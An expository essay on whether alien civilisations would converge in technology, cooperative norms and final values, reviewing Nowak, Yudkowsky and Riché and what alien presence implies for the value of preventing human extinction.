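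### Does a mature civilisation outgrow its home world?

Very old civilisations might no longer have the bodies or minds that evolution gave them. Minsky conceded that his arguments may apply only to early stages, when beings still worry about survival and control of the physical world. For later stages, he hoped only that these beings would still have some way of keeping track of space and time.

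Engineering limits would make some of their technology more alike. The diffraction limit applies to telescopes as well as eyes. Any optical telescope has to be about 3 m across to separate a planet from its star at a distance of 100 light years, if the two are as far apart as Earth and the Sun. No engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can turn more than half of that heat into work. As civilisations approach such limits, their best machines should perform more alike.

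Engineers can also reach designs that evolution can't. A partly evolved wheel would be useless to an animal, but an engineer can keep a half-built one in the workshop until it is finished. With enough knowledge, a species could redesign its own body, add new senses or change how it reproduces. This would free it from many accidents of its ancestry but also give it many more options.

Compared with evolution, deliberate design should make civilisations more alike where physics strongly favours one solution and less alike where it doesn't. As an invented example, suppose evolution can reach three equally good designs for an organ, and each species ends up with one at random. Two species then have a 1 in 3 chance of matching. If engineers can choose from 100 designs and one is clearly the best, almost all civilisations will choose it. If all 100 are equally good, the chance that two civilisations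 match falls to 1 in 100.

A civilisation may also keep harmless traces of its past. We still divide the hour into 60 minutes because Mesopotamian scribes counted in sixties some 4,000 years ago. Kershenbaum told Quanta Magazine that aliens could in principle have rockets without art or literature, but he thinks it unlikely. He believes our ancestors sang and told stories because this helped hold their groups together, and that an alien society would probably have built its technology on similar foundations. This is a stronger reason to expect singing and storytelling when technology begins than to expect them a million years later.

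Even when physics favours one design, that design is best only for a particular purpose. Two civilisations with the same physics and equally good engineers could still build very different things if they had different goals.

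## Would other civilisations have similar values?

A civilisation's members can hold several kinds of values. Instrumental aims, such as gaining resources, safety and knowledge, serve some further purpose. Social norms are rules that members of a group expect one another to follow, such as returning favours and punishing cheats. Final values are what someone wants for its own sake, such as happiness, beauty or the welfare of their children.

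Civilisations could want the same resources and follow similar rules of cooperation but still have different ultimate goals. Two armies fighting for opposite causes may both want fuel and good maps, and may both observe a truce to collect their wounded. Evidence that aliens would want energy or keep promises is therefore a weak guide to what they would do once they were rich and safe.

### Aims that serve almost any goal

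Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, better knowledge and protection from attack, so civilisations with different goals would probably seek all three. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. It is the safest prediction about alien values but also the least informative, because it doesn't identify a species' ultimate goals. A species that wants to cover its planets with gardens and one that wants to cover them with temples both need metal and energy.

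How strongly a civilisation pursues even these aims depends on its final values. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that each addition of resources brings less benefit than the last, so old civilisations may have no reason to settle whole galaxies, which could explain why we see no sign of them. If benefit rises with the logarithm of resources, going from 10 stars to 100 adds no more than going from one star to 10. But if a civilisation wants as many happy lives as possible and can support the same number around each star, going from 10 stars to 100 is worth ten times as much to it as going from one to 10.

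Expansionist civilisations could also hold most of the resources even if they were rare. If one civilisation in 100 takes 10,000 times as much as each of the others, it holds about 99% of the total. Most stars could therefore belong to expansionist civilisations even if a typical civilisation were content with a single star.

### Five routes to cooperation

Nowak defines a cooperator as someone who gives up some reproductive success, c, so that someone else gains an amount, b. In a group where everyone meets at random, natural selection always favours those who accept help and give none over those who help. Nowak's *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation* describes five mechanisms that can reverse this.

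| Route | Why helping pays | What a species needs |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Relatives carry many of the helper's genes | Relatives that stay close or recognise each other |
| Direct reciprocity | The recipient returns the favour | Repeated meetings and some way to respond to past behaviour |
| Indirect reciprocity | A good reputation attracts help from others | A way to learn how others have behaved |
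| Network reciprocity | Cooperators form clusters and mostly help each other | Neighbours who stay the same |
| Group selection | Groups of cooperators outcompete other groups | Groups that compete with each other |

The rule for kin selection comes from the biologist W. D. Hamilton. As *Evolution of Cooperation* explains, selection favours helping a relative when

r > c/b

where r is the genetic relatedness of the two, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If helping costs 1 unit and gives the relative 3, then c/b is 1/3, so selection favours helping a sibling but not a cousin. The benefit to a cousin would have to exceed 8 units. The same reasoning explains how sterile worker ants can evolve, since they pass on shared genes by helping the queen.

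The rule for direct reciprocity has the same form, but relatedness gives way to w, the chance that the two will meet again:

w > c/b

Suppose two neighbours each help as long as the other does. As before, helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives 3 to the other. If there is an 80% chance of another meeting after each one, they will meet five times on average, and each will gain 2 units per meeting, or 10 in all. A cheat would get 3 units at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. If the chance of another meeting were only 20%, they would meet 1.25 times on average and gain 2.5 units each, so a cheat would do better with 3.

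The ratio c/b can be very low when luck varies. Vallstrom describes foragers who find plenty on some days and nothing on others. Part of a large catch is worth little to someone who has already eaten but could save someone who is starving. If the giver loses 1 unit by sharing and the other forager gains 10, sharing is worthwhile for the giver whenever they have more than a 10% chance of meeting again.

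None of these five routes requires a brain, and only kin selection requires the helper and recipient to share genes or something like them. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* considers how all five might apply to cells in a tumour. Because the routes are so general, there is good reason to expect some cooperation in any species that builds an advanced civilisation. But cells that cooperate in a tumour can kill the body they live in, so cooperation within a group does not guarantee that its members will treat outsiders well.

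*Alien Axiology*, a forum post, goes much further, arguing that the values of all intelligent species tend towards cooperation because a species that abuses weaker ones invites a stronger species to do the same to it. This risk could deter a species that expects to meet a stronger one, provided the stronger one would learn of its conduct and care. Even then, the species would be behaving well out of caution, and could still want entirely different things than we do.

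### Why game theory does not choose the norms

Every country with cars has a rule about which side of the road to drive on, but the side differs between countries. Either side works as long as everyone follows the same rule. Norms of fairness can be like this too, although one norm may suit some people much better than another.

Imagine two villages that maintain an irrigation canal together. Each season it yields 10 units of food, which they divide. Either village could seize 6 units in one season, but the partnership would then end, and each village would get only 2 units in every later season. A village that receives s units a season does better to keep the agreement if

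s > 6 − 4w

where w is the chance that there will be another season. An equal split is stable if w is above 1/4. A 7:3 split is stable if w is above 3/4, because the village that gets 3 units has to value the future more to put up with it. If w is 0.9, any split that gives each village more than 2.4 units is stable.

According to the folk theorem in game theory, when players expect to keep meeting for long enough, almost any arrangement can be stable if it gives each of them more than they could secure without the others' cooperation. Each player keeps to the arrangement because the others would punish them for breaking it. Game theory therefore predicts that lasting societies will have some way of rewarding cooperation and punishing cheats, but not how much each member will get.

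Evolution might still favour some stable norms over others. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) modelled populations in which individuals earn good or bad reputations. Under the norm that emerged, individuals earn a good reputation by helping those with good reputations or refusing to help those with bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. The norm's simplicity may explain its success, which would fit Minsky's view that separate minds should find the same simple ideas.

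The simulations in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Righi and Takács, 2018) gave less uniform results. Direct reciprocity won when individuals had good memories. Without direct reciprocity, several kinds of indirect reciprocity could take over and sustain cooperation, although the most successful relied on information from closely connected groups of three. The best norm could therefore depend on how much a species' members remember and how they are connected. Even if stern-judging were universal, it would not settle who counts as a member of a society, or whether to treat other species as good, bad or irrelevant.

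### Riché's case for similar civilisations

In 2025 Maxime Riché offered an argument that goes beyond norms to what civilisations would achieve with their resources. It begins with a series of competitions that narrow down who gets to shape a space-faring civilisation:

1. Forms of life compete to produce such civilisations first. Riché expects life based on carbon and water to win and take most of the resources.
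2. Planets that stay habitable for billions of years, without being too stable, produce civilisations sooner than others. This continues the filtering of home worlds.
3. On each planet, the first species capable of advanced technology shuts out later ones. It is probably a social land animal that is unusually good at learning from others.
4. Regions with large populations, plentiful energy and good trade routes come to dominate other regions.
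5. States that encourage science and economic freedom outgrow other states.
6. Companies compete to sell digital products, and the winners have the money and computing power to develop advanced AI.
7. Individuals compete for influence over that AI.

Riché calls the winners of the last competition the civilisation's shapers. They are the smallest group whose characteristics provide 80% of the predictive power of the whole civilisation's characteristics. He suggests that on Earth they might be the 10 to 10,000 people with the most influence over AI.

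Genetic, cultural and economic competition adds to the similarity. Natural selection would tend to make food and safety pleasant and injury painful. Cultures with cooperative norms would spread, and people who broke those norms might leave fewer descendants, so the species could evolve to be more cooperative. Scarcity and the advantages of specialisation would favour trade and some form of property, which is a reason to expect similar institutions too. Riché adds that war and other disasters would remove civilisations that cooperate badly, but he thinks this effect is much weaker than that of competition.

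Finally, nobody can predict well how a civilisation's origins affect what it will do over billions of years. Riché therefore starts by assuming that ours is typical (the principle of mediocrity), and holds that only strong evidence of a difference should move us far from that assumption. He concludes that we should expect space-faring civilisations to produce similar value from the same resources. He says he has not reviewed the arguments against this.

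The competitions narrow the range of final values only if those values affect who wins. Suppose there are a million possible sets of final values. If each of the seven competitions eliminated three-quarters of the sets, about 60 would remain. But if victory depended only on ability, resources and luck, all million sets would still be equally likely among the winners, even if almost every competitor lost. Basketball teams, for example, select tall players without making their political views more alike. Also, the evidence for the last four competitions comes from human history, which is a single case.

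The step about uncertainty has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't depend on aliens resembling us. Suppose every civilisation uses its resources either well, for a value of 1 per unit, or badly, for a value of 0. If we have no idea how origins affect the outcome, we might give humanity and any other civilisation a 50% chance each of doing well. Each would then have an expected value of 0.5 per unit, even though half the time one would do well and the other badly. Riché's conclusion could therefore be right about what we should expect, given how little we know, even if civilisations differ enormously.

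### How varied could final values be?

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, imagined a species that values sorting pebbles into correct heaps above everything else, though its members cannot say what makes a heap correct. They would want resources, safety and knowledge as much as we do, and would presumably need norms for sharing gravel pits, but none of this would make them care about happiness.

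Yudkowsky suggested runaway sexual selection as one possible origin of the passion. If females happen to prefer males who build neat heaps, their sons tend to inherit the skill and their daughters the preference, so the two can strengthen each other over many generations. In this way, a species could come to care deeply about something with little practical use. Yudkowsky also warned against predicting aliens by imagining ourselves in their place, because they could have emotions we have never felt and lack ones we take for granted, such as amusement.

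Riché replies that such examples come from the whole range of possible minds, whereas his claim covers only those that shape space-faring civilisations. The distinction is fair, because a species that neglected food and offspring for pebbles would die out long before it developed spaceflight. However, evolved desires can be satisfied without serving the functions that produced them. People enjoy sweeteners that contain no calories, and many use contraception. Advanced civilisations have far more power than their ancestors to pursue such desires for their own sake, so their final values could vary much more than the needs they evolved to meet.

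It is also unclear whether human values are better or worse than average. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the introduction to Riché's series, collects earlier opinions on both sides. Brian Tomasik thought it plausible that humans are unusually compassionate, and that another species would value something else more. Anthony DiGiovanni noted that humans have extended moral concern from their tribes to other people and partly to animals, but also pointed to genocide, factory farming and how unusually aggressive we are for primates. He doubted that any argument on the question could be robust, because humans are our only example.

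People who want the future to reflect their own values have another reason to prefer a human future. Lukas Finnveden observed that if there are no objective moral truths, humans are more likely than aliens to share a given person's values, though he allowed that goals might converge. Riché's argument is for people who want to be impartial. He argues that if they value some things only because humans value them, they should also value other things only because aliens value them.

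### Can we steer only our own future?

Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, raised a different objection during a March 2025 online discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). He found it implausible that humanity and aliens would produce similar value, because he has at least some control over what humans do in the future but none over what aliens do. He also thought the best futures would be far better than middling ones, so even a little control could matter a lot.

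Riché replied that he was making a claim about the expected value of a civilisation with human or alien ancestors, not about how much difference further effort would make. He called our uncertainty the strongest argument for his claim. John answered that he had understood Riché. He said that the human future could go many ways and that he could influence which way it went.

John's point gives us a reason to improve our own future, but it does not show that our future will be better than average. Other civilisations presumably have people who try to improve theirs. Suppose a civilisation's future is worth 50 units without such efforts and 60 with them. If every civilisation makes the effort, each future is worth 60. Humanity's future would be better than average only if its efforts were unusually large or successful.

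The philosopher Will MacAskill, also in the symposium, asked what value we should assign to aliens' futures if we could raise or lower the value of our own. It seemed arbitrary to him to use the value our future has now rather than the value it would have after our efforts. He thought we should compare our prospects with those of a randomly chosen civilisation, and might reasonably conclude that ours were quite a bit better or worse. Riché accepted that the difference could become large for people who knew much more about the effects of their actions, such as those who choose the values of the first superintelligent AI.

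John also asked whether letting other civilisations take over would be much like releasing a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those its makers intended. Riché thought it would not, because alien civilisations, like ours, have some chance of giving their AI good values, so an AI already known to be misaligned should not be grouped with them.

### What would preventing extinction be worth?

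If humanity died out, other civilisations might eventually use the resources it would have used. Riché estimates that they would take about 84% of these resources. He got the figure by measuring areas on a graph from simulations that Tristan Cook published in 2022. A more conservative estimate, based on work by Finnveden in 2019, is 64%. Both estimates are based on the assumption that civilisations expand as far as they can. Riché's speculative adjustment for stars that burn out before other civilisations reach them would lower the 84% to about 79%.

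The estimate depends even more on decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, whereas evidential decision theory also counts what the action indicates about the rest of the world. A large enough universe would contain exact copies of us, who would make the same choices we do. Riché includes the effects of those copies' choices, which gives more weight to universes crowded with civilisations because they contain more copies.

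Suppose two universes are equally likely. In the empty one, humanity is alone and would use 100 units of resources, which would go to waste if it died out. The crowded one contains 20 exact copies of our civilisation. Each would use 25 units, and others would take 90% of these if it died out. If we count only our own civilisation in each universe, the total is 125 units, of which others would take 22.5, or 18%. If we count all the copies, the total rises to 600 units, of which others would take 450, or 75%. The physical facts are the same in both calculations. Riché finds that the claim that others would take most of the resources is mostly wrong if we ignore our copies.

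Let s be the share of resources that others would take, and v the value they would produce from each unit, relative to what humanity would produce. As a fraction of the value of humanity's future, the loss from extinction is then

1 − s × v

In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI*, Riché multiplies the 84% by a speculative guess of 90% for v. The product is about 75%, so preventing extinction would matter about 75% less for the very long-run future. The table shows how this reduction changes under other assumptions, using 18% from the invented example as the alternative to 84%.

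| Value others produce per unit, relative to humanity | Loss if others take 84% | Loss if others take 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 24% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 91% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| −0.5, because they do more harm than good | 142% | 109% |

With Riché's figures, raising humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth about 0.24% of the value of its future, compared with 1% if nobody else could use the resources. A 1% improvement in humanity's future would still be worth about 1% if humanity were likely to survive. The existence of other civilisations would therefore favour work on improving the future over preventing extinction. It would also make a misaligned AI that spread through space worse than one that destroyed itself along with us, because the spreading AI would take resources that other civilisations might have used well.

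The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Riché quotes, thinks it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we could affect. A later species on Earth might build a civilisation in our place, but the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued in the symposium that this was unlikely. His reason, which drew on Powell's later work, was that cumulative technology is probably not a convergent outcome. None of these calculations includes the people alive today, and David Manheim pointed out in the symposium that almost any route to extinction would kill a great many of them.

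### Cooperating with civilisations we will never meet

Estimates of alien values also matter for a 2017 proposal by the researcher Caspar Oesterheld that civilisations too far apart ever to communicate could still cooperate. If many of them reason much as we do, our decision to help others is evidence that they will decide to help us. Under evidential decision theory, this can be a reason to spend some of our resources on what they value.

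Suppose each civilisation can use its spare resources to produce either 1 unit of what it values or 3 units of what distant civilisations value, because some things are easier to produce in some places than in others. If they all help each other, each ends up with 3 units instead of 1. But they have to guess what the others want, and a wrong guess produces nothing useful. If everyone guesses correctly with probability p, each can expect 3p units, so cooperating is better than working alone only if p is above 1/3.

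Civilisations with the same final values would not need such a bargain, because each would already be producing what the others wanted. The gains come from differences we can predict. Not every difference helps, because a species that cares only about its own members gains nothing from what happens here. Knowing a civilisation's instrumental aims, such as getting energy or protection, would not help either, because we have no way to send it those things.
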